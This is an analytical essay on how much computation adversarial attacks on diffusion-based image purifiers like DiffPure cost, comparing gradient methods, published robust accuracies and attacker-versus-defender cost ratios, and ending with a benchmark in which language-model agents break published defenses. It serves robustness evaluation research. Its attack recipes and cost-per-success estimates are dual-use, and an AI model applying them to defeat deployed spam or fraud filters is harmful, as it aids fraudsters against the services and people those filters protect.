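At an illustrative rental price of $1 an hour for one graphics processor, 100 attack steps cost:

| Attack | Processor | Minutes per image | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, DiffPure | RTX A2000 | 4 | $0.07 |
| Exact, energy-based | RTX A2000 | 13 | $0.22 |
| Exact, DiffPure | RTX A2000 | 18 | $0.30 |
| Adjoint, DiffPure | RTX A2000 | 23 | $0.38 |
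| Exact, DiffPure, 128 random runs | A100 | 88 | $1.47 |
| Exact, DiffPure on ImageNet, 16 random runs | A100 | 250 | $4.17 |

The first four times come from Du and colleagues, and the last two follow from the time per attack step that Kassis and colleagues report. Attacks on ImageNet, a benchmark of ordinary photographs, cost more because its pictures are much larger. Only eight random runs fit on the A100 at once, and one attack step with those eight runs takes 75 seconds. The costs are proportional to the rental price, so they would triple at $3 an hour.

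Du and colleagues also report how long their full experiments on 510 CIFAR-10 images took, which can be checked against the per-image times. For the energy-based defense, 13 minutes per image comes to 4.6 days, and they report 4.5. For DiffPure, 18 minutes per image comes to 6.4 days, but they report 9, or 25 minutes per image. Final testing of the finished images might account for part of the difference, or the 18 minutes might come from a faster setup than the main experiments. At 25 minutes, each image costs 42 cents instead of 30.

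The number of processors is a larger uncertainty. Du and colleagues had four workstations with three RTX A2000 cards each but don't state how many cards they used for one experiment. The table's figures are based on one card. If all twelve shared the work, 18 minutes of elapsed time would be 3.6 hours of processor time, or $3.60 per image.

Measurements from other groups suggest the right figure is closer to the lower end. In the DiffAttack test, a gradient through 30 steps took 2.67 seconds for 16 pictures, so one through 100 steps should take about 9 seconds. With 20 random runs and 100 attack steps, this comes to 18 to 19 minutes per picture on a single RTX A6000. Kassis and colleagues' A100 figures give 28 minutes with ten random runs. Both cards are considerably more powerful than an RTX A2000, so Du and colleagues may well have used more than one A2000. Still, the attack evidently takes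 less than an hour on one good processor.

### The evaluator's bill and the attacker's

Testing a defense means attacking hundreds of images in each of several settings. Du and colleagues ran three exact-gradient attacks on DiffPure, which take 9 days each, and three on the energy-based defense, which take 4.5 days each. Together these six experiments take about 40 days, and the two defenses were only part of the study. The six would cost $972 with one processor per experiment and nearly $11,700 with twelve. Most laboratories can afford this, but a mistake in the code can mean waiting another nine days for a result.

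Evaluators save time by attacking only some of the test images. Du and colleagues used 510 from CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet, and Kassis and colleagues used 256 from each. If a defense classifies about half the images correctly, the 95 percent margin of error is about 4 percentage points with 510 images, 6 with 256 and 10 with 100. Attacking all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would reduce the margin to 1 point, but at 18 minutes per image it would take one processor 125 days and cost $3,000. Published figures are less precise because attacks require so much computation, which Kassis and colleagues also give as a reason for not reporting formal error bars.

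Evaluators can avoid some of their work. To account for the purifier's randomness, Du and colleagues save each finished adversarial image and purify it 50 times in a separate test, without repeating the attack. For the energy-based defense, this test takes 27 seconds per image, about a thirtieth of the time for a full attack.

An attacker often needs only one picture and can stop as soon as it works, without estimating an average or comparing perturbation limits. If 20 attack steps are enough, an exact attack on DiffPure takes under four minutes and costs 6 cents at the speed Du and colleagues report. If the attack fails on the first picture, the attacker may be able to try another, but an evaluator has to count that failure as a success for the defense.

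Kassis and colleagues argue that the surrogate attack's speed has no practical value to attackers, because they prepare adversarial pictures in advance. This is convincing for an attacker with one picture and plenty of time. But attacking a million different pictures would cost about $300,000 with exact gradients and $67,000 with the surrogate. The fraudster from the earlier example, who breaks even at $1 per attempt, could afford the exact attack on small pictures at 30 cents but would lose money on ImageNet-sized ones at $4.17, unless the attack usually succeeded early.

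These sums leave out the labor of writing the attack, which may have been a larger obstacle than the computation when DiffPure appeared in 2022. Checkpointing was already known, and attackers could rent the processors. But according to Kassis and colleagues, published attacks still computed gradients incorrectly years later, so correct code was evidently hard to write. They have since released their code as a toolkit that works with any classifier, which new attackers can build on.

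## What remained of the robustness once exact gradients were used

A modified version of the 1,500-step energy-based purifier lost most of its measured robustness when attacked with exact gradients. Hill and colleagues had reported 54.9 percent robust accuracy for the original on CIFAR-10, at the usual limit of 8/255, using BPDA, which computes gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. Du and colleagues retrained the purifier with one change to its network and attacked it with both kinds of gradient. Of 510 test pictures, the defended classifier got 431 right without an attack, 254 (49.80 percent) under BPDA and 31 (6.08 percent) under exact gradients.

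The BPDA and exact-gradient attacks both took 100 steps of the same size and averaged over 20 random runs at each step, so only the gradient differed. For this purifier, almost nine tenths of the robust accuracy measured with BPDA disappears when the attacker uses exact gradients, which takes 13 minutes per picture.

More accuracy remained under a milder limit on the overall size of the change (a Euclidean distance of 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1). Exact gradients lowered robust accuracy from 73.13 to 41.76 percent under this limit.

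### Why the original purifier needed a smooth copy

In symbols, each step of the energy-based purifier is

new picture = picture − (η² / 2) × slope of the energy + η × random noise

Here η sets the step size. An exact attack multiplies together the derivatives of all 1,500 steps. For a picture with just one pixel value, the derivative of one step is

1 − (η² / 2) × second derivative of the energy

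The original energy network uses LeakyReLU, a function with a slope of 1 for positive inputs and 0.05 for negative ones. A network built from such functions and weighted sums has a constant slope within each region of its input space, so its second derivative is zero except at the boundaries between regions. Every purification step then has a derivative of exactly 1, and so does the whole chain. BPDA assumes this same derivative, so Du and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to an attack using the exact gradient on this purifier.

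The 54.9 percent therefore did not depend on how much computation the gradient required, even though that was the stated reason for using BPDA. The purifier does respond to the attacker's changes, because an image that crosses an edge moves onto a facet with a different slope. But the derivative at a single point doesn't reflect this, so the obstacle is gradient masking, which more hardware can't overcome.

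Du and colleagues replaced LeakyReLU with a rounded version whose slope rises gradually from 0.02 to 1. The second derivative is then no longer zero, so the exact gradient contains information about how the purifier will respond. They also suggest that LeakyReLU shrinks the gradient, since five layers with a slope of 0.05 would multiply it by about 0.0000003. This explains little, because it assumes that every unit has a negative input. The rounded version also has an even smaller slope for negative inputs, yet the smooth purifier is easier to attack.

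The 6.08 percent applies only to the smooth purifier. Nobody in this exchange has broken the original with exact gradients, and the equivalence with BPDA means that a plain exact-gradient attack can't do it. When Du and colleagues ran BPDA with adaptive step sizes on both purifiers, robust accuracy was 53.50 percent for the original and 55.10 percent for the smooth copy. Accuracy on clean pictures was 81.12 and 84.51 percent, respectively. These similarities make it unlikely that smoothing created nearly all the adversarial examples, but this is an inference.

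A quick test would be to feed the original purifier the 400 pictures that the exact attack newly broke on the smooth one. This would take about three hours at the speed with which Du and colleagues check finished pictures. An attacker could also run the original purifier forwards and calculate the gradient through the smooth copy. Du and colleagues leave purifiers with non-smooth networks to future work.

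### DiffPure under different gradients

DiffPure's network is already smooth, so an exact attack can run on the defense as published. Nie and colleagues reported 70.64 percent robust accuracy with the adjoint method. Du and colleagues measured 42.75 percent with exact gradients and 50.59 percent with the surrogate attack, which differentiates through a coarser version of the purifier. The table lists these and other groups' results, all on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255. A dash means no time per image is available.

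| Defense | Gradient | Measured by | Minutes per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based, original | BPDA | Hill and colleagues | – | 54.90% |
| Energy-based, smooth | BPDA | Du and colleagues | – | 49.80% |
| Energy-based, smooth | Exact | Du and colleagues | 13 | 6.08% |
| DiffPure | Adjoint | Nie and colleagues | – | 70.64% |
| DiffPure | Adjoint | Du and colleagues | 23 | 91.67% |
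| DiffPure | BPDA | Du and colleagues | – | 86.08% |
| DiffPure | Surrogate | Du and colleagues | 4 | 50.59% |
| DiffPure | Surrogate | Lee and Kim | – | 46.84% |
| DiffPure | Exact | Du and colleagues | 18 | 42.75% |
| DiffPure | Exact | Li and colleagues | – | 45.83% |
| DiffPure | Exact, majority of ten purifications | Kassis and colleagues | 28 | 39.45% |
| DiffPure | Exact, any of ten purifications may fail | Kassis and colleagues | 28 | 17.19% |

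The attack takes 28 minutes if it runs for all 100 steps, but it stops as soon as it succeeds, so it often takes less time.

Du and colleagues checked every attack in the same way, so their results give the fairest comparison of the gradient's effect. Robust accuracy was 86.08 percent under BPDA and 91.67 percent under the adjoint method, but 42.75 percent with exact gradients, a drop of more than 40 percentage points. Measured from the published 70.64 percent, the drop is only 28 points, because that figure comes from a different test.

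The adjoint row is the least certain. Du and colleagues describe a sample of 100 images for it, but the percentages only fit a sample of 60, which would mean the attack changed the result for a single image. Lee and Kim ran the adjoint attack on 512 images and measured 74.38 percent. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, and the published details don't explain it. Both groups still found the adjoint method far weaker than the alternatives.

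Before these results, DiffPure had withstood every attack researchers tried that needed little compute. *DiffAttack* lists robust accuracies of 82.81 percent under Square Attack, 83.37 percent under a method that estimates gradients from queries, and 78.13 percent under BPDA. Testing with only these attacks would have made the defense look strong.

Exact gradients also lowered robust accuracy on ImageNet, where perturbations are limited to 4/255. When Du and colleagues attacked 100 images with 50 steps each, it fell from the published 40.93 to 22 percent with one classifier and from 44.39 to 34 percent with another. The second drop is roughly the size of the margin of error for 100 images.

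### Why the exact-gradient figures differ

With exact gradients, DiffPure's robust accuracy ranges from 17.19 to 45.83 percent in the table. Most of that range comes from how the evaluators treated the purifier's randomness.

Suppose an altered picture fools the classifier on three out of ten purifications. An evaluator who purifies it once has a 70 percent chance of counting it as robust. One who takes a majority vote will count it as robust, and one who treats any failure as a win for the attacker will count it as broken. Du and colleagues average the classifier's outputs over 50 purifications, which usually gives the same answer as a majority vote. Kassis and colleagues report results under both the majority vote and the any-failure rule, because some attackers can submit the same picture repeatedly.

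The strict count is harsher than "any of ten" suggests, because Kassis and colleagues check ten purifications at every attack step and stop at the first failure, which gives the attacker up to 1,000 chances over 100 steps. A picture that survives 99 percent of purifications would survive ten in a row about 90 percent of the time, but almost never 1,000. DiffPure also misclassifies about one clean picture in nine on a single purification, so some of these failures would happen without any attack. The 17.19 percent is a fair estimate for an attacker who can keep trying, but a less useful measure of how often a given altered picture fools the defense.

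When Kassis and colleagues raised the number of purifications from 10 to 128, robust accuracy under majority vote rose from 39.45 to 47.72 percent, even though the attack also averaged its gradients over 128 runs instead of 10.

The way evaluators measure an attack's success can also make a weak attack look strong. *DiffAttack* reported 46.88 percent robust accuracy for DiffPure, but Du and colleagues ran each of its altered pictures through 50 fresh purifications and found 61.57 percent. They warn that counting an attack as successful the first time a purified picture is misclassified during the attack overstates its strength, because many such pictures are classified correctly most of the time.

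Smaller differences come from the choice of classifier and test images. Du and colleagues used WideResNet-28-10, while the table's figures from Kassis and colleagues come from the larger WideResNet-70-16. In Lee and Kim's tests, the larger network raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 46.84 to 51.13 percent. Given these differences and margins of error of 4 to 6 points, the exact-gradient results that don't use the strict count are consistent with one another. They range from about 39 to 48 percent.

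Programming mistakes had also inflated some earlier figures. Liu and colleagues had already computed full gradients and reported 62.11 percent robust accuracy, purifying each final attacked image once. Kassis and colleagues repeated this kind of test with corrected code and found 48.05 percent, using only 10 attack steps. When each image had to be classified correctly after all of 20 purifications, the corrected code lowered robust accuracy from 56.25 to 30.86 percent. In these comparisons, the earlier evaluators had enough computing power, but their code was incorrect.

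The standard attack also needed no special additions once its gradients were correct. To counter vanishing gradients, *DiffAttack* adds a second objective that pushes each partly cleaned image away from the noisy image at the same stage. When Kassis and colleagues added this objective to their attack on DiffPure, robust accuracy under majority vote stayed at 39.45 percent. On ImageNet, the addition weakened the attack, leaving robust accuracy at 42.21 percent instead of 32.81.

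### When a cheaper gradient is enough

The compute needed to break a defense is the amount used by the least demanding attack that succeeds. For purifiers, that amount depends on how closely approximate gradients, which take less compute, match the exact gradient.

BPDA can use the gradient of a trained substitute for the defense instead of treating the defense as if it did nothing. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked defenses that compress and reconstruct each picture by training a second network to reproduce the defense's output. The second network's gradient can be useful even when the defense's own gradient isn't. This attack was one of the two most effective in their tests.

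The simple version of BPDA works best on a defense that barely changes the image, but DiffPure adds noise to the image and then reconstructs it. Lee and Kim measured DiffPure's robust accuracy at 81.45 percent under BPDA and 46.84 percent under the surrogate attack.

Evaluators sometimes use BPDA even when they could compute the exact gradient. Lee and Kim also tested ADP, a purifier that takes at most eight steps, so its exact gradient fits in memory without any special technique. Its designers had still tested it with BPDA. ADP's robust accuracy was 66.91 percent under BPDA and 33.48 percent with the full gradient. In the same comparison, DISCO, a defense that re-estimates the color of every pixel, fell from 47.18 percent to zero. About half of ADP's measured robustness and all of DISCO's came from the evaluators' choice of BPDA, when they could have run the stronger attack.

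How well the surrogate attack works depends on how coarse its version of the purifier is. Lee and Kim tried three versions against DiffPure, which itself takes 100 steps:

| Denoising steps in the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 | 46.84% |
| 10 | 50.12% |
| 4 | 62.93% |

A coarser surrogate takes less compute but makes the attack weaker, probably because DiffPure adds fresh noise at every denoising step and produces poor images when it takes only a few steps. Li and colleagues found that, with a purifier of this kind, a classifier labeled 90.49 percent of clean images correctly at 100 steps, 68.75 percent at five and 29.10 percent at two. The gradient through a purifier with so few steps only roughly approximates the gradient through the full one.

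Lee and Kim tested a version of DiffPure that denoises in ten steps and adds no noise along the way. Ten steps are few enough for ordinary backpropagation, so they could compare the approximations directly with the full gradient. Attacks with the full gradient left 35.96 percent robust accuracy, and attacks with a four-step surrogate left 36.41 percent, so even a very coarse surrogate is enough when no noise is added during denoising. The adjoint method left 70.47 percent. It was just as weak on this short chain as on DiffPure, so the length of the chain can't be the only cause of its weakness there.

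How much exact gradients strengthen the attack on the real DiffPure depends on the test. Kassis and colleagues measured 48.05 percent robust accuracy under exact gradients when they purified each finished adversarial picture once. They quote 48.28 percent for the surrogate, though Lee and Kim's paper gives 46.84. A single purification is too noisy to separate two attacks this close. With a majority vote over ten purifications, on the same classifier, accuracy was 43.75 percent under the surrogate and 39.45 under exact gradients, a difference of 11 pictures out of 256. Du and colleagues found a gap of almost 9 points when both attacks used PGD with fixed steps.

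The times from Du and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what each successful attack costs. The exact attack takes 18 minutes per picture and succeeds on a little over half of those the classifier had got right, or about 33 minutes per success. The surrogate takes 4 minutes and succeeds on about 42 percent, or 10 minutes per success. At $1 an hour for the processor, each success costs 54 cents with the exact attack and 16 cents with the surrogate. An attacker who can choose among many pictures would use the surrogate and discard the failures. One who needs a particular picture could start with the surrogate and run the exact attack only if it fails.

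The stronger surrogate in Lee and Kim's table may be no cheaper to run than an exact attack. They estimate that one experiment attacking through 30 denoising steps, with 200 attack steps and 20 random runs, would take almost ten days on an A100 processor. That is 28 minutes for each of the 512 images, so 20 denoising steps should take about 19 minutes per image. The exact attack by Du and colleagues took as long, with half as many attack steps on a weaker type of processor.

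### MimicDiffusion and the missing derivatives

MimicDiffusion reported the highest robust accuracy of the diffusion defenses discussed here, 92.67 percent. It generates a new picture from pure noise instead of cleaning the input, which it uses only as guidance. At each step, it measures how far the emerging picture is from the input and moves the picture closer. The new picture should show the same object without the attacker's small changes.

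The nudge is the gradient of the distance between the two pictures. To learn how a change in the input affects the result, an attacker has to differentiate this gradient. By default, automatic differentiation software instead treats the nudge as a constant that doesn't depend on the input. In MimicDiffusion, the input affects the result only through the nudges, so the attack had no meaningful gradient to follow. Kassis and colleagues conclude that this explains the high score.

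A new attack on MimicDiffusion restored the missing derivatives, using 128 random runs for each gradient and 128 purifications to check the result. Robust accuracy fell from the original 92.67 percent to 25.78 percent under majority vote, and to 2.73 percent under a strict count in which any failure counted. The majority vote is the better comparison with the original figure, since the strict count would lower the score of any randomized defense, but it still shows a drop of about 67 points. With a larger classifier, robust accuracy fell from the original 92.26 percent to 27.73 percent under majority vote and 4.3 percent under the strict count.

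The new attack used a lot of computation, but default software settings had hidden the weakness, not a lack of computation. An evaluator with unlimited hardware and those settings would still have measured around 92 percent. Crediting MimicDiffusion for the computation needed to attack it would reward it for a setting in the evaluator's software.

GDMP, an older guided purifier, had a milder form of the same problem. It cleans the input directly and also uses it as guidance, so an attack that ignores the guidance still gets part of the gradient. Lee and Kim measured robust accuracy of 75.59 percent under BPDA and 24.06 percent with the surrogate. Kassis and colleagues included the guidance and measured 19.53 percent. Lee and Kim also found that guidance made the purifier weaker. Robust accuracy was 38.44 percent without guidance and 6.88 percent when the guidance used a different measure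 of distance. Under BPDA, all three versions had scored around 75 percent.

### The accuracy that survives

DiffPure still classifies about 40 to 48 percent of pictures correctly after attacks with exact gradients. In tests by Li and colleagues, this remaining accuracy did not fall as the attacker's budget grew, although it should have if it too depended on the budget.

Using a denoiser that adds no fresh noise, Li and colleagues also compared a purifier that takes 100 steps with one that removes all the noise in a single step. Robust accuracy was 41.21 percent with 100 steps and 41.41 percent with one. Attacking the one-step purifier takes a hundredth of the network runs, so the difficulty of differentiating through a long chain can't be protecting these images. Li and colleagues conclude that adding denoising steps to complicate an attack is unlikely to help a defender.

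The protection seems to come from the noise that the purifier adds at the start. With five denoising steps, Li and colleagues raised the initial noise from 100 to 150 on their scale. Robust accuracy rose from 42.16 to 49.02 percent, while accuracy on clean images fell from 92.38 to 87.89 percent. The extra noise hardly changes how much computation either side needs. It makes the attack harder because the altered image has to fool the classifier under most of the noise patterns that the defender might draw.

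Compression defenses also keep some accuracy without requiring much computation to attack. Räber and colleagues tested them on ImageNet. These defenses use one pass through a compression network instead of the long chain, and the gradient is easy to compute. At 8/255, ordinary JPEG compression left 0.24 percent robust accuracy with one classifier, while two methods trained to reconstruct realistic-looking pictures left about 21 percent. Räber and colleagues state that making gradients difficult to compute is not the same as genuine robustness, but they argue that gradient masking doesn't explain this difference. They argue that the realistic detail these methods add hides the attacker's changes. They normally used only ten attack steps, so longer attacks might lower these figures.

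DiffPure's remaining robustness is modest compared with that of adversarial training. In Lee and Kim's tests with the same type of classifier, an adversarially trained network kept 66.01 percent accuracy under PGD, against 46.84 percent for an ordinary network behind DiffPure. Nie and colleagues had reported that combining the two methods improved robustness, but they had computed gradients with the adjoint method. Lee and Kim placed a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier and attacked the whole system with better gradients. Robust accuracy fell from 69.03 percent without the purifier to 58.24 percent with it. A company that had added purification because of the earlier tests would have made its system slower and less robust.

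The surviving pictures may still have adversarial examples within the limit, so a new kind of attack could lower the figure.

### A different limit on the attacker

Kassis and colleagues did bring DiffPure's robustness close to zero, but with changes that may exceed the usual per-pixel limit. Their low-frequency attack keeps the altered picture within 0.05 of the original on LPIPS, rather than capping the change to each pixel. LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look to a person.

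The purifier's random noise easily drowns out the changes made by ordinary attacks, which alter each pixel more or less independently of its neighbors. To get past this noise, the low-frequency attack passes the picture through a series of filters that blend each pixel with those around it. The attacker adjusts the blending separately for every pixel, along with a direct change to the picture, until the classifier fails. If the result moves too far from the original on LPIPS, the next step pulls it back. The resulting changes are smooth and spread over many pixels, so they can be larger without looking wrong, and more of them survive the noise.

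On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's robust accuracy under this attack was 2.73 percent with one classifier and 3.13 percent with a larger one, even though the defender took a majority vote of 128 purifications. On ImageNet, with a vote of eight, robust accuracy was zero for all three classifiers tested. Putting an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure didn't help either, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.78 percent.

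These figures can't replace the 40 to 48 percent, because they apply to a different limit. But a spammer or forger doesn't have to stay within either limit. The low-frequency attack uses the same exact gradients as the others and takes a similar amount of computation for each run through the purifier.

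## Whether the attacker's cost outgrows the defender's

On the middle position, the computation an attack requires counts as security if the defender can increase it much faster than their own. Encryption meets this condition because each extra bit of key doubles the attacker's search. With a purifier, both sides use nearly all their computation to run the denoising network, so we can compare how their computation grows by counting those runs.

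### The cost ratio

If one forward run of the denoising network is one unit of compute, the defender uses T units to purify a picture in T denoising steps. An exact attack takes S steps and averages the gradient at each step over M random runs. With gradient checkpointing, each random run uses about as much compute as four forward passes through all T denoising steps, or 4T units.

defender's cost per picture = T

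attacker's cost per picture = S × M × 4T

cost ratio = 4SM

The number of denoising steps cancels. Du and colleagues used 100 attack steps and 20 random runs, which gives a ratio of 4 × 100 × 20 = 8,000 for a chain of any length:

| Denoising steps | Defender's cost | Attacker's cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 80,000 | 8,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 800,000 | 8,000 |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 12,000,000 | 8,000 |

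This assumes that a longer chain doesn't force the attacker to use more steps or more random runs. The assumption held when Du and colleagues attacked DiffPure's 100-step chain and the energy-based purifier's 1,500-step chain with the same settings. The longer chain lost far more of its robustness.

The factor of 4 is an estimate. Kassis and colleagues found that an attack step on a fully loaded A100 takes only twice as long as purification alone, which would give a ratio of 4,000. Du and colleagues' slower checkpointing would raise the ratio to about 12,000.

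Attacking an ordinary classifier also takes far more computation than running it. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (Hou, Gao and Liu, 2025) estimates that 20 to 100 PGD steps take 40 to 200 times as much, counting a backward pass as equal to a forward one. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward one, 100 steps take 300 times as much as running the classifier. The purifier's randomness multiplies this by 20 and checkpointing by 4/3, which gives the purifier's ratio of 8,000. Without randomness, the ratio would be only 400, however long the purifier's chain.

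Suppose a service purifies a million CIFAR-sized pictures a day. Kassis and colleagues purified 128 copies together in 26.5 seconds, or 0.21 seconds each. At that speed, the service would need 58 processor-hours a day, which would cost $58 at $1 an hour. An attack that takes 8,000 times as long as one purification would run for 28 minutes and cost 46 cents, or 0.8 percent of the daily bill. At the speed measured for ImageNet pictures, the daily bill would be $868 and an attack would cost $4.17, or 0.5 percent of the bill.

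If the service made its chain ten times as long, it would pay $518 more every day, and each attack would cost about $4 more. To make one attack cost $500, it would have to spend 6.25 cents on every picture, or $62,500 a day.

The daily comparison is unfavorable to the defender, who also has to purify all the harmless pictures. If one picture in 8,000 is adversarial, the attackers together use as much compute as the service does, and above that rate they use more. The 8,000-to-1 ratio between attacking a picture and purifying one does help the defender, but adding denoising steps can't increase it.

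### More noise

That leaves the number of attack steps and the number of random runs. The noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so if the defender doubles the noise in the gradient, the attacker needs four times as many runs for an equally accurate average. The defender does no extra computation, because adding more noise to a picture takes the same single calculation. This is the kind of growth that matters under the middle position, although it is only quadratic.

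But an attacker may not need an accurate average at every step. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues attacked five defenses that other researchers had broken by averaging over randomness, but used only a single random run per step. Their attacks succeeded between 96.1 and 100 percent of the time. For four of the defenses, they needed fewer gradient computations than the earlier attacks. The largest drop, from 30,000 to 200, was for a defense that rescales images at random.

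The single-run attack works because it takes many small steps, each with a different random draw, so the randomness averages out over the steps. Gao and colleagues therefore compare attacks by the number of steps multiplied by the number of runs per step. In a test on images rotated at random by up to 90 degrees, 10 steps with 5 runs each and 50 steps with one run each both succeeded every time.

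Diffusion purifiers have more randomness than these defenses, and averaging does help against them. Kassis and colleagues calculated the gradient for one picture 20 times at each of several values of M. The differences between the results shrank quickly up to about 64 runs and then levelled off. Using 64 runs instead of 20 would raise the cost ratio to 25,600. Using 128 would raise it to 51,200, so attacking one picture would take about 5 percent of the computation the defender uses each day on a million pictures. However, Li and colleagues gained almost nothing by going from 20 runs to 40.

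Past that point, extra randomness makes some attacks fail without increasing the computation the others need. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that changes made to fool a purifier under one set of random draws have a correlation of only about 0.08 with changes made under another. The attacker needs a single change that works under most draws, and for some pictures there may not be one within the limit. If so, the defense should be credited with robust accuracy on those pictures, however much computation the attacker uses.

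Noise also costs the defender accuracy. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers, drawn from a bell curve centered on +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier answers with the sign of the number. The defense adds a random number with an average of 1. If that number also has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can shift the input by 0.5, their formulas give:

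| Classifier | Correct without attack | Share of those that survive the attack | Correct before and after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise added, classifier retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Noise added, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the share that survives, which rises when the defense adds noise and falls again as the classifier learns to handle it. The last column is closer to the robust accuracy used for purifiers, and on that measure the noise never helps. A majority vote over many runs cancels the noise and leaves the undefended classifier. DiffPure doesn't fit this example exactly, because its denoising network changes the classifier's input even on average.

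### Majority votes

If the defender purifies K copies of each picture and takes a majority vote, the defender's cost rises to K × T and the ratio falls to 4SM/K. Voting can raise the ratio only if it forces the attacker to increase M more than K-fold. Kassis and colleagues timed both sides on an A100, working on one picture at a time:

| Copies in the vote | Random runs in the attack | Time to purify | Time per attack step | Ratio by counting | Ratio by time | Robust accuracy |
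|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.3 s | 17 s | 4,000 | 321 | 35.16% |
| 10 | 10 | 6.5 s | 17 s | 400 | 260 | 39.45% |
| 128 | 128 | 26.5 s | 53 s | 400 | 200 | 47.72% |

Both ratios are for 100 attack steps. The first row's two figures differ so much because a single copy leaves most of the processor idle, so the attacker's ten runs take little longer than one. A busy service could fill the idle capacity with other users' pictures.

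Robust accuracy rose while the ratio fell, so voting can't have helped by increasing the attacker's computation relative to the defender's. Some of the benefit may come from stopping the attack at its first success, which gave it up to 100 chances to succeed by luck against a single copy and far fewer against a vote. Du and colleagues instead checked the same finished pictures with one purification and then with 50. DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 43.53 to 41.76 percent, and the energy-based purifier's fell from 8.43 to 6.08 percent.

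The attacker doesn't have to match the defender's number of copies. Hill and colleagues treat the average over all possible purifications as the true classifier and note that attackers typically estimate it with 10 to 30 purifications. An exact attack that uses 20 runs against a defender who averages 50 takes only 160 times the defender's computation. Kassis and colleagues found negligible gains from using more than 128 copies. A service would pay about $7,400 a day to process a million small pictures with 128 copies of each.

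### Using one attack many times

The ratio compares one attack with one purification, but an attacker can send the same adversarial image to many people. The attacker uses 8,000T units of computation once, while defenders use T units to purify each copy. Once more than 8,000 copies have been purified, the defenders have used more computation than the attacker.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) argues that randomness can even help an attacker who keeps submitting the same picture. A picture that fools one purification in twenty needs twenty submissions on average to succeed. The defender has to run all twenty purifications, while resubmitting the picture takes the attacker almost no computation. Limiting attempts would stop this at a login page, but Kassis and colleagues point out that attackers can retry freely against spam and phishing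 filters, which often keep no record of earlier submissions.

An attack on one system may also work on others. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) warns that attackers can often work out how a system prepares its inputs, because the number of common methods is limited. They can then build attacks that transfer between models. If several companies use the same public purifier, an attacker can reuse all of the attack code and probably many of the attack images.

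Theory doesn't guarantee this kind of transfer at the budgets discussed here. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2026) distinguishes tasks on which every model has some attack from tasks on which a single attack beats all models. Its theorem guarantees either such a single attack or a defense only when the stronger side has roughly the square of the other's resources, which is far more than 8,000 times the defender's computation.

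### Cheaper attacks and cheaper chips

Attackers can also reduce the computation each attack takes. The surrogate attack differentiates through a coarser purifier, so its computation depends on the length of the coarse chain, while the defender still has to run the full one. With 10 denoising steps instead of 100 and no need for checkpointing, the ratio drops from 8,000 to 600. If the defender lengthened the chain to 1,000 steps and a 10-step surrogate still worked, the ratio would drop to 60. A longer chain would then put the defender at a greater disadvantage, although a very coarse surrogate weakens the attack on DiffPure.

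Hou and colleagues found another way to reduce computation. The image changes only slightly from one PGD step to the next, and after a few steps the values inside the network barely change either. Their method checks each layer's input and reuses the layer's previous output if the input has changed by less than a chosen fraction. Reuse would normally cut off the gradient, so the method passes an approximate gradient back through the layer.

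On CIFAR-10 and two other image benchmarks, this attack was stronger than three standard ones at every budget tested, and its advantage was largest at small budgets. In adversarial training, it nearly matched ordinary PGD with less than 30 percent of the computation. A similar reduction would lower the purifier's ratio from 8,000 to about 2,400.

Running time may fall by less than 70 percent, because Hou and colleagues count the share of full operations and the method still sends gradients back through the layers it skips. They tested ordinary classifiers, and the saving may be smaller for a purifier. Its fresh noise changes the network's inner values on every run, which leaves less to reuse unless the attacker repeats the same noise from step to step.

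Cheaper hardware doesn't change the ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's, because both sides pay the lower price. But it does weaken deterrence, since the money an attacker can make from a successful picture doesn't fall with the price of computing. If rental prices halved every two years, the $4.17 attack on an ImageNet picture would cost less than $1 after a little over four years. The service could keep the attack at $4.17 by spending its own savings on a longer chain, but then its bill would never fall.

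### Agents that write the attack

Writing a correct attack on DiffPure took researchers years, and this labor may have protected purifiers better than the computation did. AI agents could greatly reduce it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can break published defenses on their own. The benchmark has 51 implementations of defenses from research papers and 24 tidier ones from a self-study course. An agent receives the defense's code and 1,000 pictures and has to return altered versions within the limit. A defense counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half its accuracy on clean ones.

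The best agent in the first version, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 research defenses. It worked in four stages, and most of its failures came early:

| Stage | Defenses that reached it |
|---|---|
| Run the defense correctly | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Attack with a single gradient step | 13 |
| Attack with PGD | 11 |

Human attackers of purifiers also made mistakes when making the defense differentiable. Old software was another obstacle, and no agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Giving an agent the published attack on a defense didn't noticeably help.

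The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports higher scores. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30 percent of the research defenses, and several agents together broke 37 percent of them and 87 percent of the course versions. These results are from 2025, and models have improved greatly since then, so agents can probably do better now.

The agents were also cheap, at 51 cents to $3.74 per defense. The cheapest agent broke about 13 percent of the research defenses, at roughly $4 for each one broken. An attacker pays this once per defense, so over a thousand pictures it adds less than half a cent to the cost of each. For purifiers, the toolkit that Kassis and colleagues released already contains the hardest part of the work.

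### Keys with room to spare

Attacks on encryption also get easier as computers and methods improve. RSA encryption is secure only while nobody can split a large public number into its two prime factors. In 2020, researchers factored RSA-250, an 829-bit public challenge number.

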